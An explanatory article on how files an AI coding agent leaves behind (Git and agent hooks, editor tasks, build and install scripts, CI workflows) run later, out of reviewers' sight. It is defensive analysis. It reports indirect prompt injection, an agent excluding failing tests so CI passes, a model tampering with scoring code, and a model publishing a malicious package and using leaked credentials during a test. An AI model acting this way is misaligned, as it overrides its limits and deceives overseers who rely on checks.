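# Deferred execution artifacts and the limits of human review of AI agents' work

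## What reviewers see and what runs later

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools to edit files and run commands in a loop until it has completed a software task. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example. If a developer asks it to fix failing tests, it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant code, edits that code and runs the tests again. Anthropic tells users that the agent can run any command they could run themselves.

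Much of what an agent does takes effect while it is working. But an agent may also leave behind a settings file, a script or a downloaded package that does nothing until somebody commits, builds, installs or opens the project, perhaps days later. A deferred execution artifact is anything an agent leaves behind that runs or takes effect later, when a person or an automated system performs some ordinary action, called the trigger. People often review an agent's work before relying on it, between the writing and the trigger. How much this review protects them depends on how closely what they read matches what runs.

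### How a change reaches a running program

An agent works in a workspace, the directory of project files that it can change. Many projects keep the history of those files with Git, a version-control program. Developers tell Git which files to track, and each commit adds the current state of those files to the history. A reviewer normally reads a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from tracked files.

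Teams often add a further step, the pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that other people review before anyone merges it into the project. GitHub is the largest website for sharing code, and its *About pull requests* explains that a PR there brings together a description, the diff and the results of automated checks. *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends reviewing the changes one file at a time and marking each file as viewed. A progress bar counts the viewed files.

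Reviewers read source code, which is text. A build turns that code into the build output, a program or package that a computer can run or install. Continuous integration (CI) services automatically build and test a project when its files change, so a change can start running on a server before anyone has finished reading it.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and in practice it changes if any byte of the data changes. People can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file, or whether the file that runs is the one they read, but they can't tell from the comparison whether the file is safe.

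### The four stages

An agent writes a deferred execution artifact, and the agent's session ends. A person then reviews the work, and a trigger later runs the artifact with that person's permissions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the spacing in her project's files consistent. The agent tidies the files and, to keep them tidy, sets up a hook, which is a command that a tool runs automatically at a fixed point. This hook starts a formatting program each time she commits. This is an ordinary use of a hook. Git's manual suggests using one at this point to check code style, and the default one looks for stray spaces at the ends of lines. The agent reports that it has finished, and the session ends. The developer reads the diff, sees neater files and is satisfied. Two days later, she changes one line herself and commits it, and Git starts the hook, which runs the formatter.

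No agent is active at that moment. Git runs the formatter with the developer's permissions, so the formatter can read and change whatever her account can, including private documents and the keys she uses to sign in to other systems. A formatter doesn't need this access, but any other command in its place would have it too. When a CI service triggers the command, the command runs with the service's permissions. These can be considerable, as Nakibly and Babo (2026) note in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, because a CI environment often includes access tokens and other secrets.

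The end of the session matters because many controls on coding agents apply only to the agent's own actions. Claude Code can ask the user before it acts, although users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By default, recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Neither control applies when the developer commits her one-line change, because the commit is her own action.

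Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the second model, partly because people can review those edits later through version control. That reasoning holds for tracked files that somebody reads, but is weaker for everything else in the workspace. Anthropic now has separate rules for writes to protected locations, including Git's directory and the settings of common code editors.

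### Three gaps between review and execution

Sometimes the diff does not show the file at all. Git keeps its hooks in a directory it does not track, so the formatting hook never appeared in what the developer read. *Isolation layers*, from the software company Docker, lists kinds of files that run code during ordinary work and tells users to check hooks separately for this reason. Git also does not copy these hooks when someone clones a project. A colleague who reviews the PR therefore cannot see the hook but is not exposed to it either, and the risk stays on the machine where the agent worked.

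Reviewers won't find a file by reading the diff more carefully if the diff doesn't include it. The remedy is to stop the agent from writing to places the diff doesn't cover, or to move the settings into files that it does. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* describes the second approach, in which the project keeps its environment configuration in tracked files, so that changes to the environment appear next to changes to the code.

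In other cases the diff shows the file, but nobody inspects it. The agent might have put the formatting command in a tracked settings file, as one short entry among forty changed files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check agents' work. When reviewing code from an agent, 56% said they inspected diffs, and 55% of those who answered a question about difficulties said that large or multi-file changes were hard to review. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. These self-reports do not measure how many problems the developers would catch, but they suggest that a file can appear in a diff without being read. The remedies are smaller changes and compulsory review of the few kinds of file that can start a program by themselves.

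The remaining possibility is that the reviewer inspects the file but something different runs. The developer could find the hook, read all of it, and learn only that it starts a program with a certain name. If the copy of the formatter on her machine changes before her next commit, the hook will run different code from what it would have run when she read it. The same problem can arise when a reviewer reads source code, because the computer runs the build output, which may differ from the source.

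This can happen without an attacker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how generated files, caches, installed packages or running processes can carry over from an earlier attempt at a task when successive attempts share one workspace. A later test result then reflects these undeclared leftovers as well as the code under test. A reviewer may therefore see a pass that the reviewed code would not produce on its own.

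The remedy here is to check that what runs matches what people reviewed. A team can record a package's hash at review and refuse any package with a different hash. Reproducible builds let independent parties repeat a build and compare the results byte for byte, and related methods test whether a compiler, the program that translates source code, has been compromised. None of these checks makes up for a missing review. A reproducible build can still contain a harmful line that nobody read, and repeating the build will not reveal a hook that sits outside it on one developer's machine.

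### Where a harmful effect comes from

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it misjudges what an action will affect, it follows instructions planted by an outsider, or it pursues a goal of its own. The first two are both errors made in trying to help, so they count here as one origin, a mistake.

*VibeGuard* (2026), a proposal for automated checks on AI-generated code, describes a mistake that does no harm until the code is published. Build tools can produce source maps, files that help developers trace a fault in a finished program back to the original source. An AI assistant will turn on source maps when a developer asks, and the build will succeed. Unless prompted, however, the assistant will not add the rule that keeps the maps out of the published package, so the source code is released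 with the product. *VibeGuard* traces a leak of Claude Code's own source to this combination of settings. Such an error is hard to catch in a diff because it is a missing line, and all the lines the reviewer sees are correct.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider can therefore plant instructions in a web page, a bug report or a project file, and an agent that reads them may follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats it as the primary threat to coding agents.

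Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million bug reports, PRs and comments on GitHub for text that the website hides from human readers but that agents receive in full. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that the project's own maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run CI. The figure is best read as a lower bound on planted instructions, since the search covered only one website and would miss instructions written in plain view. It also counts attempts, most of which may fail.

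Evidence for the third origin is recent. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. In September, however, it described one model's conduct as misaligned. During a cybersecurity test, the model had published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. This counts as deferred execution because the package took effect only when other people's computers installed it. Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond the exercise, and attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. The case is therefore evidence of an agent pursuing its assigned task by means it should have rejected, rather than of a secret aim.

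Artifacts from all three origins run in the same way. Git runs a hook regardless of why it is there, and a build tool applies a setting whether it came from carelessness or malice. A defence that limits what can run at the trigger therefore works without anyone having to know the agent's motive. Anthropic makes a similar argument for auto mode, where the response to a dangerous action is to block it, whatever the cause.

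How well review works probably depends on the artifact's origin. A mistake ends up wherever the agent happened to be working, but an outsider, or an agent pursuing the wrong goal, can choose the place where reviewers are least likely to look. Reviewers who catch most of an agent's mistakes may therefore catch a smaller share of the artifacts that were placed deliberately.

### Why a sandbox does not cover the trigger

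A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, write and reach while it runs. Docker's version gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent has full control inside the virtual machine but cannot see the other programs on the developer's computer. Removing the sandbox deletes everything inside it.

But an agent's work is useful only if it leaves the sandbox. By default, starting an agent with Docker shares the current project directory with the sandbox, so the agent's edits appear on the developer's computer immediately. Docker lists workspace changes among the things that cross from the sandbox to the host. When the developer later commits or builds, her tools read those files and run whatever programs the files specify, outside the sandbox. The sandbox has not failed, because it confined the agent's processes and the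 new processes belong to the developer.

Makers of agent software warn that what an agent writes inside a sandbox can later take effect outside it. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the code editor's sandbox covers the commands its agent runs and the web addresses the agent fetches, but not the editor itself or the ordinary terminal window in which a developer might later build the project. Zed does not let a sandboxed agent even request permission to write to Git's directory, because hooks written there would run outside the sandbox. Anthropic likewise warns that settings written in a sandboxed session can take effect without the sandbox at the next launch, and advises users to follow an unattended run with a review of the locations they left writable.

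Stricter separation helps with part of the problem. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of the project and can only read the original, so it cannot place a hook in the developer's own Git directory. The developer fetches the agent's changes as commits, which she can examine before merging. Once she merges and builds them, though, they run with her permissions. A University of Cambridge guide for software teams notes that isolation does not show whether an agent's code is correct or safe to ship. Docker tells users to treat files from a sandbox as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

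Another option is to sandbox the developer's tools as well. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole code editor and everything it starts, including hooks, which would bring many of the triggers on her machine inside the sandbox. This would not protect the colleague who downloads the merged change, the CI service that builds it, or the customer who installs the finished program.

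## Hooks and project settings that run on ordinary actions

A hook can tidy code or look for passwords left in a file by accident. But Git does not examine what a hook does. Several other kinds of project file can start a program in much the same way.

### How a Git hook runs

A Git hook is usually a file in the hooks directory, inside the hidden directory where Git keeps a project's history and settings. Git runs the file at the event that matches its name, such as just before a commit or before a push, which sends commits to a server. Git's manual explains that the sample hooks Git supplies do nothing until somebody renames them. Git also ignores a hook file that lacks permission to run.

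When a developer commits, Git looks for a hook with the matching name and runs it from the project's top directory. If a hook that runs before the commit fails, Git abandons the commit, so a style check can keep untidy code out of the history. A single commit can trigger four different hooks, according to Git's list of events, and merging and pushing have their own. A developer can tell Git to skip the checks for one commit, but some of the commit's hooks can still run.

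A Git hook runs with the permissions of whoever ran Git. *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a 2017 message to Git's developers, gives the example of a shared project directory. If the person with the fewest permissions can write a hook there, that hook may run commands with the permissions of the person who has the most. A sandboxed agent that can write to the hooks directory is in a similar position to the person with the fewest permissions.

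The diff leaves these hooks out because Git does not track its own directory. Putting the agent on its own branch, a separate line of changes within the project, does not help. Docker's *Workspace trust* describes its branch mode as a convenience rather than a security boundary, because the agent can still access the full repository (the project and its Git history).

Cloning a project does not copy its local Git settings or hooks, so it is generally safe to clone an untrusted project and read its history, according to Git's documentation. A project received as a zip file is less safe, because the zip file can include Git's directory with the hooks already in place.

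Until Git 2.54 was released in April 2026, a developer could find all of a project's hooks in one directory. Developers can now also define hooks in Git's configuration files. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) explains that these definitions can apply to one project, to all of one user's projects or to a whole machine. Several hooks can now run for the same event. Git runs the configured hooks in the order it finds them, then runs the one in the hooks directory.

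The change makes hooks easier to share and harder to check by hand. A developer who looks in the hooks directory after an agent's session, as Docker advises, will no longer find every hook. Git provides a more complete check, a command that lists the hooks that will run at a given event and can also show the configuration level each one comes from. The developer has to run it for each event she cares about.

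### Editor tasks

Code editors can also run programs. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a task is a saved command for a job such as compiling the project or running its tests. According to Microsoft's *Integrate with External Tools via Tasks*, a project's task definitions are stored in a settings folder inside the workspace. A task normally runs only when the developer chooses it from a menu, but its definition can set it to run when the folder opens. Either way, the command runs on her machine with her permissions. A task can also require other tasks to run, so choosing one may start commands defined elsewhere in the file.

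Task definitions are ordinary project files that teams usually commit, so they appear in the diff and reach everyone who clones the project. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* warns that someone who has cloned a project could run a malicious task without knowing it. A colleague who reviews a pull request can see a new task but not a new Git hook, and is also more exposed to the task than to the hook.

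Some settings start programs in less obvious ways. A project's editor settings may contain the location of a linter, a program that looks for common errors as the developer types. If an agent changes that location, the editor will start a different program. The diff shows only a new value for an existing setting, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a personal preference.

### Agent hooks and local tool servers

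Coding agents have their own hooks, which run at fixed points in the agent's work. In Claude Code, these points include the start of a session, the moment before the agent uses a tool and the moment after it edits a file. Hooks are defined in a settings file in the project or in the user's home directory. When the agent reaches one of these points, Claude Code runs the commands in the matching hooks.

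An example hook in Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* runs a formatter on every file the agent edits. When this hook succeeds, Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation, so the developer can tell that it ran only by looking at the edited file or checking separately. Anthropic also suggests asking Claude to write hooks, so an unfamiliar hook is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

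An agent hook becomes a deferred execution artifact when one session writes it and a later session runs it. The user triggers it by starting the agent again or just asking it to edit a file. VS Code added agent hooks in its February 2026 release (GitHub, 2026), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex also has them.

Codex loads hooks from both the user's settings and the project's. OpenAI's *Hooks* states that a project's hooks do not replace the user's, and that Codex starts all hooks that match the same event at once. One hook therefore cannot prevent another from starting, so a developer who writes a hook to enforce her own safety rules can't rely on it to block a hook that came with the project.

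A local tool server is a program on the developer's machine that gives an agent extra abilities, such as searching a database. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools. Language servers are background programs that provide an editor with code completion and error messages. A project's settings can specify which server to start. The editor or agent then starts it when the project opens, and the server runs with the user's permissions.

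Unlike most hooks, a server keeps running, so deleting its definition may leave the program active. According to Zed's *Worktree trust*, the code editor Zed restarts when a user clears earlier decisions about which projects to trust, so that no untrusted server keeps running. After removing a suspicious server from a project's settings, it is sensible to also restart the editor and the agent.

### Which of these files the diff shows

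The first five rows of this table follow Docker's list of files that run code during ordinary work, and the last three add the newer Git hooks, agent hooks and tool servers.

| File | Trigger | Does the ordinary diff show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks in the hooks directory | Committing, pushing and other Git actions | No |
| CI configuration | Pushing to the server | Yes |
| Build files | Building the project or installing its packages | Yes |
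| Editor configuration | Opening the project, or choosing a task | Yes |
| Scripts and other executable files | Running them, directly or through another file | Yes, but not line by line for compiled programs |
| Git hooks in configuration files | Committing, pushing and other Git actions | No |
| Agent hooks | Starting the agent, or an action by the agent | Only those in the project's own files |
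| Settings for local tool servers | Opening the project or starting the agent | Only those in the project's own files |

Each "yes" assumes that Git tracks the file. The diff leaves out files that the project tells Git to ignore and new files that the developer hasn't yet added to Git. A PR shows new files because someone has committed them by then. A developer who checks an agent's work on her own machine may therefore miss a new settings file that her colleague would later see in the PR.

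Docker tells users to review these files before they commit, build or open the project in an editor. But many people read diffs in their editor, and opening the project there is one of the triggers in the table, so they need a way to open a project without running anything in it.

### Approving a whole folder

VS Code's Workspace Trust feature opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, where the developer can read and edit files but tasks, debugging and AI agents are disabled. VS Code also limits extensions and ignores project settings that could start a program. It blocks the terminal by default, because a terminal can run code from the folder as it starts, for example when it loads a file of environment variables. Once the developer is satisfied, she can trust the folder, and her decision covers everything in it, including subfolders.

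Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) introduced the VS Code feature that asks users whether they trust a project's authors. It explains that the editor cannot tell whether code is malicious, but the user usually knows where it came from. If the user says yes, the editor and its extensions can run code from the folder, and VS Code does not ask again.

VS Code's trust question is sensible for a stranger's project but fits an agent's changes less well. VS Code's own agents cannot run in Restricted Mode, so the user must have trusted the folder before an agent wrote anything there. That decision also covers whatever the agent has added since. The project's authors now include an agent that may have made a mistake or followed instructions planted by an outsider.

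Tasks that run when a folder opens face a second check. VS Code never runs them in an untrusted folder, and in a trusted one they are off until the user allows them. But VS Code asks only once per workspace, so this permission also covers tasks added later. If the developer allowed automatic tasks last year for one that rebuilt the project's documentation, she will not see a new request when an agent adds another today.

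A member of the VS Code team defended the folder-wide approach in February 2026, in comments reported in Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026). He argued that running a project's code is part of the editor's purpose, since completion, compiling and testing all depend on it. He added that users who trust a malicious folder would still be vulnerable even if automatic tasks were off by default. His wording suggests that these tasks were on by default at the time, though they are now off by default.

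He is probably right that switching off one feature would not protect someone who has trusted a malicious project, because so many other features can run code. His argument is a weaker justification for letting trust last indefinitely. A stricter design could withdraw trust when certain files change and leave the editor's features available the rest of the time.

Developers can get part of this benefit manually. VS Code lets them withdraw trust at any time, so a developer could return the folder to Restricted Mode after an agent's session, read the changes and trust the folder again. She could also fetch the agent's work into a separate, untrusted folder. Microsoft suggests keeping unfamiliar projects under a separate parent folder, and warns that a folder inside a trusted parent is trusted automatically.

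Both habits depend on somebody remembering them. They also apply only to VS Code, so a commit from an ordinary terminal will still run a Git hook. Microsoft also says that Restricted Mode cannot stop a malicious extension from running code.

### Approving a single hook

Codex loads a project's hooks only if the user has trusted the project's Codex settings, and the user must then review and trust each hook separately before it can run. Codex records this trust against a hash of the hook, so it marks any new or changed hook for review and skips it until the user approves it. At startup, it warns the user that hooks are waiting for review. Installing a plugin, a package of extra features, does not approve the hooks inside it.

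A toy hash shows how the comparison works. Suppose a hook definition consists of two words, one for the event and one for the program to run. For each letter in turn, the hash function multiplies the running total by 31, adds the letter's position in the alphabet and keeps the last four digits.

The hook definition "edit tidy" runs a program called tidy after each edit. Its hash is 2676. The developer reads and approves the definition, and the agent software stores the hash. A later session changes the definition to "edit tidyall", which has the hash 2061. Because this differs from the stored hash, the hook does not run until the developer reviews it again. If someone restores the old definition, the hash returns to 2676 and matches the stored approval.

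The toy hash has only 10,000 possible values, so two definitions would sometimes share one by chance. A modern cryptographic hash has so many possible values that nobody can in practice find two definitions that share one.

Unlike folder-wide trust, the approval lapses when the hook changes, so no one has to remember to withdraw it. The drawback is that users face more requests, which they may approve without reading. However, hooks change much less often than an agent runs commands. A request to review a hook the developer did not know about is unusual enough that she may well stop to read it.

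Companies can decide which hooks to trust instead of leaving the decision to individual users. Codex treats administrator-supplied hooks as trusted, and the administrator can block all others. OpenAI also provides an option that skips the review for automated jobs whose hooks somebody has vetted elsewhere, so the protection then depends on that earlier check.

### What an approved definition leaves open

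A hook definition often contains little more than a script's name and location. OpenAI's examples point to separate script files, some in the user's home directory and some in the project. OpenAI describes a review of the exact hook definition. If the hash covers only that text, changing the script will not change the hash.

In the toy example, an agent adds twenty lines to the file called tidy, but the hook's definition stays "edit tidy" and its hash stays 2676. The stored approval still matches, so the next edit runs all twenty lines, even though the developer approved the hook before the agent added them.

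Editor tasks and Claude Code's hooks can both call a separate script stored in the project. Microsoft's example of a custom task runs a test script from a workspace folder, and one of Anthropic's sample hooks runs a project script. Claude Code can record or block changes to its settings during a session, but this feature covers settings files and skills (packaged instructions for the agent), so it may not cover a separate script that a hook calls.

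If Git tracks the script, the diff will show the twenty new lines, but they will look like a change to an ordinary project file. The settings that make the script run automatically have not changed, so they may not appear in the diff. Reviewers need to know which scripts the project's hooks and tasks call, and to read changes to those scripts as carefully as they would read a new hook. A team could keep such scripts in one folder so that changes to them are easy to spot.

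Another option is to write the whole command in the definition, so that the hash covers it. This works for short commands, but even those usually start another program, which the hash does not cover. Anthropic's formatting example, for instance, is a single line that relies on a separately installed formatter.

A company can also put the scripts where the agent cannot change them. For hooks that administrators supply for Codex, the company's own software installs the scripts in a directory it manages. If the developer's account cannot write to that directory, an agent running under her account can't either, so protection no longer depends on the hash alone. Some products also restrict the agent's writing directly. Since the release described in Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), VS Code has by default required confirmation for agent edits to files whose names begin with a dot.

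### Disclosures and changes in 2026

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported that trusted programs outside the sandbox had run files that coding agents wrote inside it (Miner, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, 2026). Antipov's news report *Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI и Antigravity* (2026) names the four affected products in its title. Codex now has the hook review described above, which would hold back an unreviewed hook but would not stop a developer's other tools from running a file in the workspace.

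Shortly before those reports appeared, Microsoft changed how VS Code handles trust in new folders. The editor used to ask about trust as soon as someone opened a folder, before they could look inside. Since the June 2026 releases, summarised by GitHub (2026), people can browse the folder first and trust it when they are ready. Because the question no longer blocks their work, developers have less reason to answer yes just to get past it.

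These approvals work only if the software runs nothing from the project until the user has decided. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, but that it returned in June and a second one was still open on 1 September. Because an update can undo an earlier fix, makers need to test with every release that nothing from the project runs before the user decides. Until they do so reliably, it is safer to open an agent's unreviewed work in a sandbox or on a machine that holds no valuable passwords or keys.

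## Build, install and test scripts

Hooks and editor tasks are optional, but most software has to be built or installed before anyone can use it, and both steps often run code that the project supplies. A developer who tries out an agent's change may therefore run some of the agent's code before she has finished reading it.

### Why building a project runs its code

A build file contains the instructions for turning source code into a program. The simplest ones only list the files to compile. Many builds must also check which libraries are installed, generate some source files from others, and adapt to the operating system, so build tools usually let the build file run commands. The build tool cannot distinguish a command that looks for a library from one that copies a private key, and it runs both with the permissions of the person who started the build.

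In some programming languages, compiling a project also runs parts of it. A Rust package, for example, can include a build script, which Rust's build tool compiles and runs before compiling the rest of the package. It can also include macros, some of which are small programs that the compiler runs to generate more code. Reviewers can easily overlook these programs because they look like the ordinary source code around them. Some language servers also run them to show accurate error messages, so opening a trusted project in an editor can run much of the same code as building it.

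An agent often has a good reason to edit these files. If a developer asks for a feature that needs a new library, the agent will probably have to add a line to the build file. Reviewers can't treat every edit there as suspicious, so they have to work out what each one does.

### One package from source to installed files

Suppose the formatter tidy, from the earlier example, is a small Python package. Its Git repository contains the source code and a project file that names a build backend, the program that builds the package. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) note in *No Snake Oil* that a backend may run arbitrary Python code supplied by the project during the build.

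To prepare a release, tidy's maintainer runs a build tool from the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), the group that maintains much of Python's packaging software. The tool creates a temporary environment, installs what the build needs and starts the backend. PyPA's *How it Works* describes the two resulting files: a source distribution, which is an archive of the source code, and a wheel, which is a zip file that an installer can unpack directly. By default, the tool builds the wheel from the source distribution. The maintainer uploads both files to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most people install Python software.

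When a user installs tidy, her installer, pip, normally chooses the wheel. *Use “pip install” safely* explains that installing a wheel only unpacks it and moves its files into place. None of tidy's code therefore runs during installation. If the maintainer published only a source distribution, pip has to build a wheel on the user's machine, which runs the same build code that ran on the maintainer's computer.

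pip's *Build System Interface* sets out the stages of that build. After creating a temporary environment and installing the listed build dependencies, pip can ask the backend whether it needs any more. It then usually asks for the package's metadata, such as its name, version and dependencies, and finally tells the backend to generate the wheel. Each request can run project code, so pip may run some of tidy's code just to learn which other packages tidy requires.

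| Step | Whose machine | Does project code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the source distribution | The maintainer's or a CI service's | It can, through the backend |
| Building the wheel | The maintainer's or a CI service's | It can, through the backend |
| Uploading both files | The maintainer's or a CI service's | No |
| Installing the wheel | The user's | No |
| Installing from the source distribution | The user's | It can, at each request to the backend |
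| Starting the formatter | The user's | Yes |

The temporary environment, which the pip documentation calls isolated, keeps the packages used for the build apart from the user's own, so that an old version of a build tool does not replace a newer one. It is not a sandbox, so the build code can still read the user's files and use their network connection. Since version 18.0, pip has also been able to build a package's build dependencies from source, so installing one package can run the build code of several others.

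pip's *Secure installs* warns that pip's default behaviour includes running arbitrary code from packages. It recommends two settings, one that refuses source distributions and one that requires every download to match a recorded hash. Refusing source distributions prevents build code from running during installation. Neither setting limits what the formatter does once she starts it.

### Package managers' defaults

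A package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, can run code at installation more directly, by defining scripts that the package manager runs before or after installing it. Bun's *Lifecycle scripts* gives the example of a package that uses one to build a component for the user's type of machine.

A project may depend on hundreds of packages, many of which the developer didn't choose but other packages require. Kochan (2025) writes in *pnpm in 2025* that for years an install meant trusting all of them to execute arbitrary code. According to GitHub, which runs npm, attackers use install scripts to steal credentials because they don't have to wait for anyone to use the package.

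The main JavaScript package managers now restrict these scripts by default.

| Package manager | Default for dependencies' install scripts | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | Run only for packages on a built-in list of popular ones, or on the project's own list | Built-in list added in December 2023 |
| pnpm | Blocked unless the project allows them | Version 10.0, January 2025 |
| Yarn | Blocked, with exceptions for individual packages | Version 4.14, April 2026 |
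| npm | Blocked unless the project allows them | Version 12, July 2026 |
| Deno | Blocked until the user approves them | No date in its documentation |

*Bun v1.0.17* (Sumner, 2023) announced Bun's built-in list, which at first covered the 500 most-downloaded npm packages. Yarn changed its default on 17 April 2026. Deno has a command that shows which packages have scripts awaiting approval. npm made the last of the dated changes, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed that it had taken effect.

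GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the new default also covers builds that npm used to start automatically. A package with a certain kind of build file could trigger compilation without defining an install script, so someone who checked only the package's list of scripts would have missed it. Version 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and web addresses unless the user allows them, partly because a Git dependency could sometimes run code even with scripts turned off.

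These defaults restrict a project's dependencies, but not the project itself. When a developer installs her project's dependencies, npm still runs the install scripts that the project defines, and npm's documentation lists seven kinds. An agent working on the project can edit all of them. The diff will show such an edit, so the defence depends on the reviewer recognising that the new line will run at the next install.

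The list of approved packages also needs review. Npm writes it to a tracked project file, so a script that used to run without notice now needs a visible line in the diff. But an agent that can run commands or edit the file may be able to add the approval itself. Pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that pnpm installations fail by default if a dependency has an unapproved build script, so an agent might approve the script just to get past the error and finish its task. Reviewers should treat a new entry as a request to run another program on their machines.

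If a project approves a package by name, the approval still applies to later versions, even if their scripts differ from the one somebody checked. This is the same weakness as approving a hook without covering the script it calls. For this reason, pnpm warns users to take care when updating trusted packages. It also lets them limit an approval to particular versions.

Even a perfect block on install scripts would only delay some attacks. A harmful package can put the same code in its ordinary source files, where it runs when the developer starts her program or a test loads the package.

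### When a change alters its own checks

Tests are programs, and running them also runs the code they test. In continuous integration (CI), a tracked workflow file specifies which events start the checks and which commands to run. When someone pushes a change or opens a pull request, the CI service prepares a machine, fetches the code and runs those commands, which may install dependencies, build the project and run its tests.

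Attackers can target the workflow itself. Dietrich and colleagues describe how attackers took over the GitHub workflow of ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the wheels it published.

Another common weakness is a workflow that starts when a PR arrives from a fork (someone else's copy of the project) and runs the untrusted code with access to the project's secrets. In June 2026 GitHub changed its standard tool for fetching code to refuse code from forks in the situations that attackers exploit most often, unless the project opts out. This change probably helps less with coding agents, because an agent working under a developer's account often pushes its changes to a branch of the project itself, which the restriction does not cover.

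A harmless-looking change can also make the checks less informative. Suppose a project has 120 tests, and an agent's change breaks three of them. The developer asks the agent to make the checks pass, and it edits the test settings to exclude the folder that contains those three tests. The CI service runs the other 117, which all pass, and the PR gets the same green tick as if the agent had fixed the fault.

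A passing CI check shows only that the workflow's commands finished without reporting an error. This is normally useful evidence because somebody chose the commands before the change existed. But if an agent's change affects what the commands test, the pass is not independent evidence that the code works. The agent can do this by editing the workflow file, a script it calls or the tests. A CI service can guard against edits to the workflow file by using the existing project's version, but the scripts and tests still usually come from the proposed change.

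Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers some evidence that training can encourage this kind of behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could score well by cheating. In later cybersecurity simulations, the model was willing to tamper with the code that scored its own work. None of the publicly available models tested in the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment does not show how often ordinary agents weaken their own tests.

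Banning agents from editing tests would not work well, because a new feature needs new tests and a deliberate change in behaviour makes some old ones wrong. A team can instead run the previous version of the tests, with the previous settings, against the new code. In the example, 117 of the 120 tests would pass, and the reviewer would see the three failures and could decide whether the agent had broken something or the tests were out of date. The old tests don't cover the new feature, so somebody still has to read the new ones.

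PyPA merges a change to its build tool only after a maintainer approves it and the checks pass, and it applies extra security rules to changes in workflow files. One rule requires contributors to pin each outside component of a workflow to an exact commit, so that the component cannot change later without a visible edit. A pull request that alters the tests influences the checks, so the maintainer's approval is the only requirement it has not influenced. The value of that approval depends on how often people review changes to CI.

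### The xz Utils release archives

Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. In March 2024 a developer investigating slow remote logins found that two recent releases of XZ Utils contained a backdoor, hidden code that could give an outsider access to some machines running them. By then the releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux. The backdoor came from a person who had earned trust within the project over about two years and become one of its maintainers.

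The XZ Utils project published its source code in a public Git repository and in release archives, and Linux distributors commonly built from the archives. According to the public vulnerability record, CVE-2024-3094, the build process extracted precompiled code from a disguised test file and used it to modify the finished library. The test file was in the repository, but the instructions that started the extraction were only in the release archives, so building from the repository alone would not have produced the backdoor.

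The case mainly illustrates the third kind of gap, in which a reviewer inspects the source but something different runs. Someone could have read every build file in the repository without seeing the instructions that mattered. The disguised test file also shows how a file can appear in a diff without anyone inspecting it properly. It contained binary data, which a diff cannot display as readable lines, and a compression project has ordinary reasons to keep damaged or unusual test files.

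Release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference between the archive and the repository did not have to look suspicious. Similarly, in Python, Dietrich and colleagues note that the project file in a source distribution is frequently a rewritten version of the one in the repository. A simple comparison would therefore raise many false alarms. A stronger check is to rebuild the package independently from the repository and compare the result with the published package.

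### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on the real PyPI during Anthropic's cybersecurity test. The exercise required it to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve secret information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model learned that the company's staff were supposed to install a package that did not exist, and it used that package's name for the one it created and published.

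Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. Anthropic later said it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the model while installing the package, and the model used them to access the vendor's live database.

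This is the first kind of gap, because the people whose machines ran the package never saw it in a diff. The model published it directly to the registry, without a PR or a reviewer. The scanners inspected the package partly by installing it, so their safety depended on what the sandbox contained. A scanner that runs unknown code should not hold credentials that give access to anything valuable.

A waiting period would have protected most ordinary users, because this Python package was available for only an hour. The JavaScript package manager pnpm now blocks installation of versions less than a day old by default, and the same delay could work for any registry that removes malware quickly. The delay would not work for the scanners, which have to examine new packages before anyone else uses them.

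Anthropic changed its view of the model's conduct as it investigated. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. By the end of August it also described two alignment problems, and in September it concluded, as mentioned earlier, that the conduct was misaligned. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By biased reasoning it meant that the model tended to explain away signs that the internet was real, and by recklessness that the model was willing to cause harm to complete its task.

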